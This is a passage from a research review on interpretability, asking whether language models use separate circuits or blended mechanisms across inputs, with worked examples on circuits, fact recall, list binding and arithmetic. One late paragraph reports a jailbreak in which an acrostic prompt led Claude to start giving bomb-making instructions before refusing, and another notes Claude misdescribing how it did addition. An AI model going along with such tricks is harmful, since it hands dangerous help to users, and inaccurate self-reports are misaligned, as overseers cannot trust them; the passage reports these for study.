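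The model suggests that matching would last if it could become as accurate as memory. Singh and colleagues therefore made the final image identical to its match in the prompt, instead of a different drawing of the same character. Matching then persisted in both the small networks and 12-layer transformers.

Strategies that share parts are harder to separate with ablation tests. Ablating the second layer here would ruin both strategies, which might suggest there was only one. An experimenter would have to intervene on each of the first layer's two roles to tell the strategies apart.

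### Do the weights depend on the input?

Most of this evidence compares training conditions, not inputs. In the formula from Wurgaft and colleagues, p depends on the amount of training and the number of tasks, but not on the prompt. Park and colleagues likewise fitted one set of mixing weights to many sequences at each checkpoint. Taken literally, both describe a trained network as a blend with the same proportions for every input.

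A network could do better by adjusting the proportions to the prompt. In the urn example, a particular sequence with 60 red balls in 100 is about 8,500 times as probable under the generalising predictor as under the memorising one, because neither training urn is likely to produce it. After seeing this sequence, an ideal network would cut the memorising predictor's weight from p = 0.99 to about 0.01. It would memorise on familiar tasks and generalise on unfamiliar ones, almost as if it had separate modes.

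Real networks seem to make at most a small adjustment of this kind. Park and colleagues found that networks did slightly better on new chains than a fixed blend predicted. They suggest, but have not tested, that a circuit might activate memorisation more for sequences from the training chains. Performance on new chains deteriorates as memorisation takes over, which should not happen if the adjustment were strong. But the deterioration could also mean that the generalising circuit has disappeared, so the network has nothing to switch to.

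The close fit on training chains is weak evidence on this question. A context of 400 states contains about 40 transitions from each of the ten states, and estimates from that many transitions typically differ from the true probabilities by about 0.05. Memorising and generalising from transitions therefore give similar predictions on training chains, so the proportions could vary between sequences without much effect on the fit.

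There is better evidence that the proportions vary with prompt length. Park and colleagues report that, after enough training on 32 chains, a network relied mainly on memorised chains when the context was short and on the frequencies of states when it was long. As a result, a little context made its predictions on new chains worse before more context improved them. They describe this variation within one trained network as a blend that changes with length.

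Partial memorisation might produce a sharper division. Gibson and colleagues estimate that the share of training chains a network eventually memorises starts to fall above roughly 256 chains and reaches zero at about 5,000. Between those numbers, a network would memorise only some of its training chains, and might process sequences from memorised and unmemorised chains differently. But counting memorised chains requires a cut-off, so the share alone doesn't show whether chains fall into two groups or vary continuously in how well the network has memorised them.

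## Do language models use different circuits for different inputs of one task?

For small transformers trained on Markov chains, researchers can calculate what each ideal algorithm would predict. Nobody can do this for ordinary text, so researchers who study full language models compare circuits instead. They check whether the circuit a model uses for one prompt also accounts for its behavior on other prompts of the same task.

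### How averaging hides differences

Most circuit searches average attribution scores over a dataset of prompts for one task. They then keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, usually at least 80%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* objects that this procedure assumes the model handles every prompt the same way. The procedure always returns one circuit, even if the model uses two.

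Chen and colleagues found their two nearly disjoint GPT-2 circuits on indirect object identification (IOI), one of the most studied tasks. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should name the recipient, Mary.

To see what averaging does when the mechanisms clearly differ, the researchers mixed prompts from two tasks in equal parts. The earlier example of arithmetic and boxes was one mixture. The result was starker in GPT-2, where they mixed IOI with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. The circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than an empty circuit. But the circuit from the mixture scored 0.63 on both tasks, at least as high as each task's own circuit.

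The mixed circuits are mostly unions of the separate tasks' circuits. In the arithmetic and box mixture, 15% of the connections belonged only to the arithmetic circuit, 55% only to the box circuit, 28% to both and 2% to neither. But averaging doesn't always merge mechanisms. With EAP, the cruder attribution method, the same mixture gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on boxes. A researcher who saw only the final circuit could not tell which mechanisms it had merged or left out.

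### Moving circuits between variants of a task

It is harder to tell whether prompts of a single task need different mechanisms. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding (the box prompts, which list the item in each box and ask about one of them). Some variants changed the wording or the order, some added people or items, and others replaced names with labels such as "Person X". They compared only variants that differed in one respect, and built each circuit from the top 5% of connections.

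| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe one task, and a different choice of tasks would change them.

In all three models (GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), IOI prompts with names and IOI prompts with letter labels formed a neither-way pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompts with a third person and prompts with a distracting extra sentence also formed one. The other three neither-way pairs all involved the last of eight positions in an entity-binding list.

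These seven pairs are the best evidence for separate modes, but three of them failed only narrowly in one direction. Their shortfalls were 0.059, 0.064 and 0.078, compared with allowances for sampling error of 0.053, 0.047 and 0.058.

In some cases where two circuits each failed on the other's prompts, a circuit found on a third variant worked on both. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit from passive sentences ("John was given a drink by") scored 0.99 on names and 0.80 on letters, compared with 0.93 and 0.84 for the circuits found on those prompts. The passive sentences contained no letter labels, so a search on them would not be expected to find a mechanism needed only for letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for the seventh list position scored higher on the first and eighth positions than the circuits found on those positions. When two circuits fail on each other's prompts, this therefore shows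 that the searches found different circuits, but not that the model needs different parts for the two kinds of prompt.

Some one-way transfer may occur because the search found a worse circuit for one type of input. In GPT-2, the circuit found on IOI prompts that name the giver first scored 0.85 on passive sentences, where the passive circuit itself scored only 0.52. On the giver-first prompts, the passive circuit scored 0.72 and the giver-first circuit scored 0.85. These results count as one-way transfer, but the search on passive sentences may have found a poor circuit. The allowance for sampling error would not correct for that, because it covers variation in the test prompts but not in the search.

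Overlap between circuits doesn't predict transfer well either. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. For comparison, two random circuits of this size would score 0.026, and circuits from two halves of the same variant scored 0.58.

The clearest sign of a gradient is the Qwen2.5-7B result mentioned earlier. Each prompt contained an entity-binding list of eight items, and only the position of the queried item varied. The circuits for neighbouring positions had a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76, and the index fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 for the first and eighth positions.

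Faithfulness changed less evenly. The first position's circuit scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on positions one to seven, then dropped to 0.27 on the eighth. The eighth position's circuit scored 0.93 on its own position and at least 0.86 on every other position. This looks like gradual change along most of the list with a step at the end. Other researchers have found that entity binding combines three interacting mechanisms, and a shift in their proportions could produce both the gradual change and the step.

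### Grouping prompts before searching for circuits

To avoid averaging, the researchers propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups the prompts first and then finds a separate circuit for each group. The version they tested uses the clustering described earlier, which compares prompts by the connections that carry most of their attribution.

The clustering algorithm did much better than random grouping on mixtures of tasks. In GPT-2, it produced seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task, although it had no task labels. Circuits from the IOI clusters scored well on IOI and poorly on sequence completion, and circuits from the sequence-completion clusters did the reverse. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks because every random group contained a mixture of tasks.

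Clustering had a smaller advantage over random grouping within a task. It separated the variants in all seven neither-way pairs. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts were in a cluster that one variant dominated, compared with 50% for random groups. The resulting circuits each covered a different variant in four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in two. On the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

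The algorithm also separated inputs whose circuits were practically interchangeable. In Llama-3.1-8B, it perfectly separated sums such as "10 + 50 =" from questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:", and the circuits for the two forms had a Jaccard index of only 0.35. But on each form, the two circuits' scores were within 0.03 of each other. Clustering on attribution can therefore separate questions by phrasing even when the circuits for the two phrasings work almost equally well on either one.

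The number of groups is uncertain too. The gap statistic, which the researchers did not use for single tasks, gave a median of ten groups for sets of only two or three variants. The model may divide prompts more finely than the researchers did, or the prompts may vary along a continuum.

### Circuits for single prompts

Tracing a separate circuit for each prompt avoids averaging over prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by working out why each attention head attends to a particular token. They split the head's input into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the directions the head uses to compute attention. They then remove the most influential pieces, called signals, one at a time until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that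 produced the signals, and so on back through the model, gives a circuit.

The method needs only one run of the model and no altered prompts, so the results do not depend on a researcher's choice of alterations. However, it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to produce a signal.

The researchers wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The recipient comes first in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", and the giver comes first in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". They traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, then clustered the circuits by how many signals they shared.

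| Model | How the circuits grouped |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Two clean clusters, one for each order of names, with no clear grouping by wording |
| Pythia-160M | Many small clusters that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by order |
| Gemma-2 2B | A tendency to separate by order, but with blurred boundaries and clusters that cut across both order and wording |

In GPT-2, the two clusters differ largely in the signals that one attention head receives. Head 9 in layer 9 copies the recipient's name to the output in both cases. When the giver comes first, four earlier heads mark the recipient's name with a signal that the researchers' automatic method labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and the copying head attends to the marked name. When the recipient comes first, that signal would mark the giver's name, so the head relies on more general signals about repeated and parallel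 structure. The signals that reach the head at the final word point in partly opposite directions in the two cases (their cosine similarity is negative).

So the same component can take part in two different procedures, and ablating whole heads would probably not reveal this. The labels are somewhat uncertain because a language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the GPT-2 signals passed the test for having a meaningful label. The comparison also uses just one representative prompt from each cluster, and the two prompts differ in wording as well as in the order of names.

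The transfer tests make the GPT-2 split look less complete. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the recipient-first circuit scored 0.52 on giver-first prompts, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on those prompts. The giver-first circuit scored 0.55 on recipient-first prompts, close to the 0.59 of the circuit found on them. The signals can therefore form two clean clusters even when one circuit transfers well to the other's prompts, which suggests two procedures that share many of their parts.

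### Circuits across languages

Franco and colleagues also translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese, and traced 800 prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same heads and MLP layers were active in every language, but the signals between them often differed. The circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others.

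The average distance between two languages' circuits rose with the distance between the languages. The correlation was 0.83 for a standard measure of syntactic distance and 0.88 for a measure based on language families. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. We would expect this gradient if some pairs of languages share more small parts than others, and it is hard to reconcile with a separate mode for each language.

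But four languages give only six pairs. Three are English and a Romance language, and the other three are two Romance languages, so the difference between English and the Romance languages could explain much of the correlation.

### How much of the variation is noise?

Comparing circuits for single prompts is only informative if a search on one prompt finds the connections that matter for it. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) shows that a standard search method, EAP-IG, often misses them. The paper compared circuits in GPT-2, each with 1,000 connections. Circuits found from single IOI prompts recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on those prompts, while one circuit for the whole task recovered about 65%. If each prompt had its own mechanism and the search could find it, the single-prompt circuits should have done better.

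The search failed to find a faithful circuit on one IOI prompt, but searches on other IOI prompts found small circuits that worked on that first one. Wu and Barez attribute such failures to noisy gradients and to scores that don't account for how connections act together. To address this, they run the search on a prompt and each of nine paraphrases, then keep the circuit that works best on the original.

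They also applied this method to MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, using Llama-3.2-1B. A circuit with 5,000 connections, 1.3% of the total, recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour on a question, on a measure that penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. The ordinary search needed about 200,000 connections to do as well. Picking the best of ten circuits favours lucky ones, but luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. For one IOI prompt, all of the circuits, including the one for the whole task, shared 66 of their 500 connections.

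These results are evidence against treating every difference between two prompts' circuits as a difference in mechanism. Some of the differences are errors in circuits that share the same core. But random errors alone would not group GPT-2's circuits by the order of names in the prompt, so noise explains the scatter within clusters better than it explains the clusters themselves.

### Shared components, different neurons

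Whether circuits appear to differ between inputs depends on the size of the parts as much as on the noise. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models, using both whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and individual MLP neurons as parts. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of the prompts. The table gives their results with EAP-IG.

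| | Whole components | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Llama-3.2-3B seems to use one set of components (a circuit) for all prompts of a task, but it uses nearly the same set for other tasks. The circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Shared components are therefore weak evidence that the model solves two prompts in the same way.

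At the level of neurons, the mechanism looks more like many small parts. In a model with 230,000 neurons, a prompt's circuit would contain 23,000, of which only about 900 would belong to the task's circuit. Ablating the task's circuit usually damages performance on the task far more than ablating the same number of random neurons, but for IOI it left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of features gave much the same results as circuits made of neurons.

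Noise probably accounts for some of the low reuse among neurons. Changing the attribution method also altered the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and a second method, relevance patching, found component circuits for the same task with a Jaccard index of just 0.23, while the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56.

Franco and colleagues also found that the result depended on the level of detail. Their clusters were clearer when they compared connections than when they compared components, and clearest when they compared signals. A researcher could use the same prompts to argue for one IOI circuit or for several, depending on which of these they compared.

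### How far do templates produce the clusters?

Nearly all the clusters come from prompts that researchers built from templates, and some reflect little more than the template. Two of Pythia's clusters differ in whether people "were working at" a place or "were commuting to" it. The representative circuits for the two wordings use mostly the same heads with the same signals, so they hardly count as two strategies. One difference is that a head acts a second time in the "commuting to" prompt, perhaps because "to" now appears twice and the model has to tell the two apart.

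But templates can't be the whole explanation. Franco and colleagues gave the same prompts to all three models and found three different patterns, so the clusters depend on the model as well as on the text. GPT-2's split held across 15 wordings, and the wordings themselves did not form clear clusters. In the other set of experiments, clustering completely failed to separate entity-binding prompts with commas from those with full stops, so a consistent difference in the template does not always show up in the attribution scores.

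The order of names in GPT-2 is therefore the best candidate for separate modes, although the two procedures share components and one circuit largely covers both. The list positions in Qwen2.5-7B fit a gradient better, except for the step at the end. Overlapping mechanisms, or circuits of unequal quality, would explain most of the one-way transfers at least as well as separate mechanisms would.

Li and Subramani ask whether researchers should redefine a circuit as a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies across inputs. This definition would suit the list positions, because the change across them is mostly gradual and a fixed circuit for each position would divide it with seven boundaries. Testing the definition on ordinary text would require prompts that nobody had already sorted into variants. The MMLU questions are closer to this, but Wu and Barez used them to measure how small a circuit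 could be, not whether the circuits fall into groups.

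## What happens when several mechanisms act on the same input?

A model can use different circuits for different prompts, and it can also apply several mechanisms to one prompt at once. Researchers have found as few as two mechanisms in some tasks and thousands of small ones in others.

Much of the evidence comes from direct logit attribution, which measures what each component adds directly to the logits. A transformer computes its logits by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed matrix. Because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, researchers can multiply the output of a single attention head or neuron by the same matrix to see which words it makes more or less likely. This needs only one run of the model and no ablation, but it misses components that act only through later ones.

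### Stored facts against statements in the prompt

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. All 10,000 prompts used facts that the model got right without the false statement. With the false statement, GPT-2 favoured the false word in 96% of cases, and the larger Pythia-6.9B in about 70%.

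In GPT-2, the average logits of both words rose together, from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end, and the false word's logit was clearly higher only after the fifth layer. This suggests that the model had not switched recall off, although part of the rise for "Apple" may just reflect that the sentence calls for a company name.

Several heads copied the false word, while the heads that supported the fact mostly suppressed the false word and did little to promote the fact itself. Two heads in the last layers supplied about 70% of the attention heads' support for the fact. They attended to the false word, "Google", and lowered its logit. Ablating both cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised the share to about 50%, and a similar change to three heads had the same effect in Pythia.

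These results fit a weighted blend, because strengthening one mechanism changed many of the answers. But the 50% figure is a share of prompts, so it doesn't show how closely matched the mechanisms were on each prompt. The same is true of the even split in the label-swapping test of Singh and colleagues. The balance did vary with the prompt. Models gave the true word more often when it was closer in meaning to the false one, and Pythia-6.9B did so in almost 45% of cases for the most similar pairs.

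The division of labour between attention heads may not hold in newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Two mechanisms could still compete in such a model, but an auditor might not find a few heads that control the outcome.

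One mechanism can also switch another off. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit, active by default, that makes Claude decline to answer questions. A question about a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities, which inhibit this circuit. The made-up name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate those features, so the model says it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. This is closer to discrete strategies than to a continuum, although inhibition can be partial.

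### Contributions that add up to a fact

Mechanisms can also support the same answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They found four mechanisms that add to the logit of "Italy":

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject.
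- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLP layers also promote many countries, without favouring the right one.

The model outputs the correct answer because it is the only word that all the mechanisms promote. The invented numbers below show how this works with two of the mechanisms and three possible answers.

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits from subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
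| Logits from relation heads | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Final probability | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Either mechanism alone would give "Italy" a probability of only 49%. Averaging predictions, as the small transformers trained on Markov chains seem to do, would also give 49%. But adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so two weak and partly wrong mechanisms can together produce a confident answer.

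Several results suggest that the mechanisms contribute largely independently. One subject head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt was about his country. Relation heads promoted much the same list of cities for every subject, although preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The study used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted the model as correct on a prompt if the answer was among its ten most likely words.

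The number of mechanisms depends partly on a cut-off. Chughtai and colleagues counted an attention head as a subject head if its attention to the subject added over ten times as much to the right answer as its attention to the relation. They counted it as a relation head if the reverse was true, and called all other heads mixed. Heads also specialise by topic (one promotes "basketball" but no other sport), so at a finer level recall looks more like many small parts.

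Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the general idea with a network that has to recognise multiples of 6. It could add 1 to the logit for "yes" if a number is divisible by 2, add another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtract 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, even though no single component detects them.

### Three ways to find an item in a list

The weights in a blend can change from input to input. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) showed this for entity binding, the task behind the earlier box prompts. For example, a prompt might list what four people love (ale for Ann, jam for Joe, pie for Pete and tea for Tim) and then ask what Tim loves.

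The model could find the answer by position, using the fact that Tim is in the fourth pair. It could also use a lexical mechanism, which retrieves the item bound to the word "Tim", or a reflexive mechanism, which follows a pointer to the word "tea" itself.

The reflexive mechanism is needed because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in the list, so the model can't have stored at "Tim" that he goes with tea. An earlier step has to find the right pair and create a pointer to "Tim".

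On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the output can't show which one the model used. The researchers separated them with a second prompt, which pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and ends with a question about what Ann loves.

They copied the activations at the last token of this prompt into the run on the first prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer. Following the copied position (the second pair) would give "jam", following the copied name (Ann) would give "ale", and following the copied pointer would give "pie". If the copied activations had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

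With 20 pairs or larger groups in the list, position dominated at the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from groups close to the indicated position, which suggests that the model located the position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise. Which of them mattered more depended on whether the answer came early or late in its group.

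The researchers summed this up in a formula for the logit of the item in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex(L) · [i = L] + w_ref(R) · [i = R]

P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ depends on P. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights to Gemma-2-2B's answers for 8,000 combinations of P, L and R, and held some back for testing. The table shows how closely different versions of the formula matched the model, where 1 is a perfect match. Each group here had three items.

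| Version of the formula | Answer is first in its group | Answer is second | Answer is third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, with no blurring | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The view in the last row, which most earlier work supported, matched the model less well on average than assuming every item was equally likely. The three-mechanism pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

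This is strong evidence that all three mechanisms matter, but weaker evidence that they blend on individual inputs. For each combination, the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 150 runs before fitting the formula, which would hide any switching between runs. The mechanisms do affect one another, which counts against completely separate modes. The lexical mechanism's contribution grew when it pointed close to the positional mechanism's position, and shrank when it pointed close to the reflexive mechanism's position.

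The shifting weights help explain why circuits for neighbouring list positions overlapped more than circuits for distant ones in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They may also explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the pairs, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first pair.

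### Good mechanisms outvoted by bad ones

Because a model adds up the contributions of its mechanisms, it can also contain a mechanism that gives the right answer and still get the answer wrong. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on lines of code that needed one to four closing parentheses. All seven were perfect on lines that needed one or two, but most did badly on three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

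The researchers used direct logit attribution to see which answer each component favoured. Of the 1,024 attention heads in CodeLlama-7B, 34 favoured the right answer at least 70% of the time on one or more of the four versions of the task. Of these, 27 did so on only one version, and one did so on all four. That head was more accurate than the full model, which averaged 96%.

Most components promoted wrong answers along with the right one. One neuron in CodeLlama promoted a single parenthesis when its activation was negative and three or four when it was positive. It therefore helped on two versions of the task, but its effect did not distinguish three parentheses from four.

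To test whether faulty mechanisms were outweighing sound ones, Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. Boosting the same heads left accuracy on one and two parentheses almost perfect, so the boost did more than favour longer answers.

The prompts all followed one template in which only a number changed, so the method may work less well on real code. Simple addition also doesn't fully explain how the mechanisms combine. When Rai and colleagues also boosted five heads that act at earlier positions in GPT-2 Medium, accuracy fell from about 100% to 4%. These heads affect the answer only through later components, and amplifying them apparently disrupted those components.

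### Arithmetic with thousands of small rules

Arithmetic may involve far more mechanisms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue that language models calculate with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each narrow down the answer. For each of the four basic operations, they studied 3,200 neurons in Llama3-8B, the 200 most important in each of 16 layers. They classified 91% of these as following recognisable rules, such as responding when the first number is even or when the result lies in a certain range.

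"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" uses 226 − 68 = 158 as its running example. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Suppose there are three other rules, simplified for illustration: one favours results between 140 and 160, one favours even results, and one favours results that end in 8. Each rule adds one vote to every number that fits it.

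| Candidate | 150–180 | 140–160 | Even | Ends in 8 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 gets all four votes, although none of the rules performs subtraction or singles out 158 by itself. If each vote adds 2 to the logit, 158 has a probability of only 19% among the numbers from 0 to 999, because many others have two or three votes. If each vote adds 4, the probability is 84%.

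The example also shows why ablating one rule may change little. Without the rule for even numbers, 158 is still the most likely output, with a probability of 78%, because every number that ends in 8 is even. But without the rule for a last digit of 8, 158 is only as likely as five other even numbers.

Real models respond to ablation in a similar way. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and generally fell less on other prompts. Disabling neurons from several of the rules that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number from rules that didn't apply.

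Incorrectly answered prompts had more relevant neurons on average than correctly answered ones, so the mistakes were not due to a shortage of rules. In total, however, the neurons for incorrectly answered prompts added slightly less to the right answer. Some failed to respond to numbers that fitted their rule, and others promoted the right answer only weakly.

### One procedure or many rules?

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a different account of the same ability. It finds that three language models represent a number by its size and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together these form a generalised helix, a spiral in many dimensions. When GPT-J adds a and b, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer.

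Rules and circles can describe the same neuron. A neuron that follows the circle of 10 responds most strongly to every tenth sum, so it seems to follow a rule for the last digit. The circle of 2 gives a rule for odd and even numbers, and the circle of 100 gives a rough range. The neurons seem to follow separate rules when examined one at a time, but together they may carry out one smooth procedure.

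The circles combine roughly by adding their scores for each possible answer. Suppose the four circles count equally and each adds cos(2πd/T) to the score of an answer that is wrong by d, where T is the number of steps after which the circle repeats. For 36 + 59, the correct answer 95 scores 4, while 94 and 96 score only 1.12. But 85 and 105 score 3.81, because three of the circles give them the same score as 95. A model that relied on these circles would therefore need another source of information about the rough size of the sum.

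Each of Claude's two paths for this sum similarly supplies part of the answer. If one path estimates that the answer is between 88 and 97, and the other gives a last digit of 5, only 95 fits both. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the 1, so the model's own explanation is poor evidence of which mechanisms it used.

The helix and memorised-rule accounts still differ in important ways. Waves fitted to GPT-J's most important neurons recovered about 75% of the performance that the neurons' actual inputs gave, so the waves missed something. The helix also explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B than of the other models, perhaps because Llama3.1-8B adds differently. The neurons that failed to respond to some numbers covered by their rule fit a patchwork of memorised rules better than smooth waves. But the helix,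 unlike a bag of unrelated rules, predicts how rules for different sums are related.

### Self-repair makes "used" ambiguous

Ablation may not show which of several mechanisms produced an answer, because other components can change their output to make up for the missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared how much each layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B contributed directly to recalling a fact with how much the answer changed when that layer was ablated. Some layers contributed a lot, but ablating them changed the answer little because compensation typically restored about 70% of the original output. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups.

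Suppose that mechanism A adds 10 to the right answer's logit, and mechanism B normally adds nothing but supplies 7 when A is missing.

| What the experimenter ablates | Logit of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| A | 7 |
| B | 10 |
| A and B | 0 |

By direct attribution, A contributes 10, but ablating A suggests that it contributes only 3. B looks irrelevant when it alone is ablated. So the model used A in the sense that A produced the answer, but it could have answered without A.

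A network can compensate for an ablated component without a backup that activates only after a failure. If two copying heads add 10 and 4 to a word's logit, and a suppressing head, like those in GPT-2, subtracts half of whatever they add, the total is 7. Ablating the stronger copying head reduces the total to 2, a loss of 5 instead of 10, because the suppressing head now subtracts 2 instead of 7.

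Real models can also contain several groups of components that are each sufficient for the same task. Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping groups of four heads in Pythia-6.9B, and boosting either group raised accuracy at closing four parentheses to about 100%. It would therefore be misleading to call either group the model's mechanism for closing parentheses.

Self-repair can therefore hide the ablation results that separate modes would otherwise produce. A network may normally rely on a single mechanism for a group of inputs, yet still handle them correctly when that mechanism is removed. Ablating mechanisms in combination would reveal this, but the number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism, from 16 for four mechanisms to more than a million for twenty. Copying activations from another prompt, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, is less likely to trigger compensation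 because it redirects the mechanisms without removing them.

### From a blend to a near-choice

The cases fit different pictures of how computation varies.

| Case | Closest picture | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fact against a false statement | Weighted blend | The balance on individual prompts is unclear |
| Answering or declining | Separate modes | Inhibition can be partial |
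| Recalling a fact | Weighted blend | Individual heads specialise by topic |
| Finding an item in a list | Weighted blend, with weights that depend on position | The formula was fitted to averages over many runs |
| Closing parentheses | Many small parts | A few heads work on several versions of the task |
| Arithmetic | Many small parts | The same neurons may form one smooth procedure, closer to a continuous family |

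Blends are common inside these models, but the output can still look like a choice. The softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, exaggerates differences between them. Suppose that two mechanisms support different words, that their contributions add up to s, and that the first supplies a share w of this. If no other words matter, the probability of the first mechanism's word is

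p = 1/(1 + e^(−s(2w − 1)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as the gate in the earlier example, and s sets its steepness. When s is 5, a 60:40 split gives the first word a probability of 73%. When s is 15, the same split gives it 95%, and both words have at least a 10% chance only if the first word's share is between about 43% and 57%. If the model always outputs its most likely word, even a 51:49 split makes it output the first word every time.

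Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the softmax also helps explain why models learn to add up imprecise mechanisms. A mechanism that promotes some wrong answers does little harm as long as the right answer ends up scoring much higher. The softmax then makes the answer more certain without selecting a mechanism, since all of them support the same word.

Later layers can also shift a blend further towards one mechanism, because they respond to what earlier layers have added. The features for known entities do this when they inhibit Claude's default refusal. But later layers can also weaken the leading answer, so extra layers don't always push a network towards separate modes. In GPT-2, the last attention layer reduced the false word's lead over the factual one by about 0.8 logits.

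Generating text makes the choice between mechanisms firmer, because the model has to continue from each word it adds. Anthropic describes a prompt that tricked Claude into spelling "BOMB" from the first letters of other words, and Claude then began to give instructions for making one. Features that promote grammatical and consistent text pushed it to finish the sentence, and it refused only in the next one.

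## Does routing in mixture-of-experts models divide computation into separate modes?

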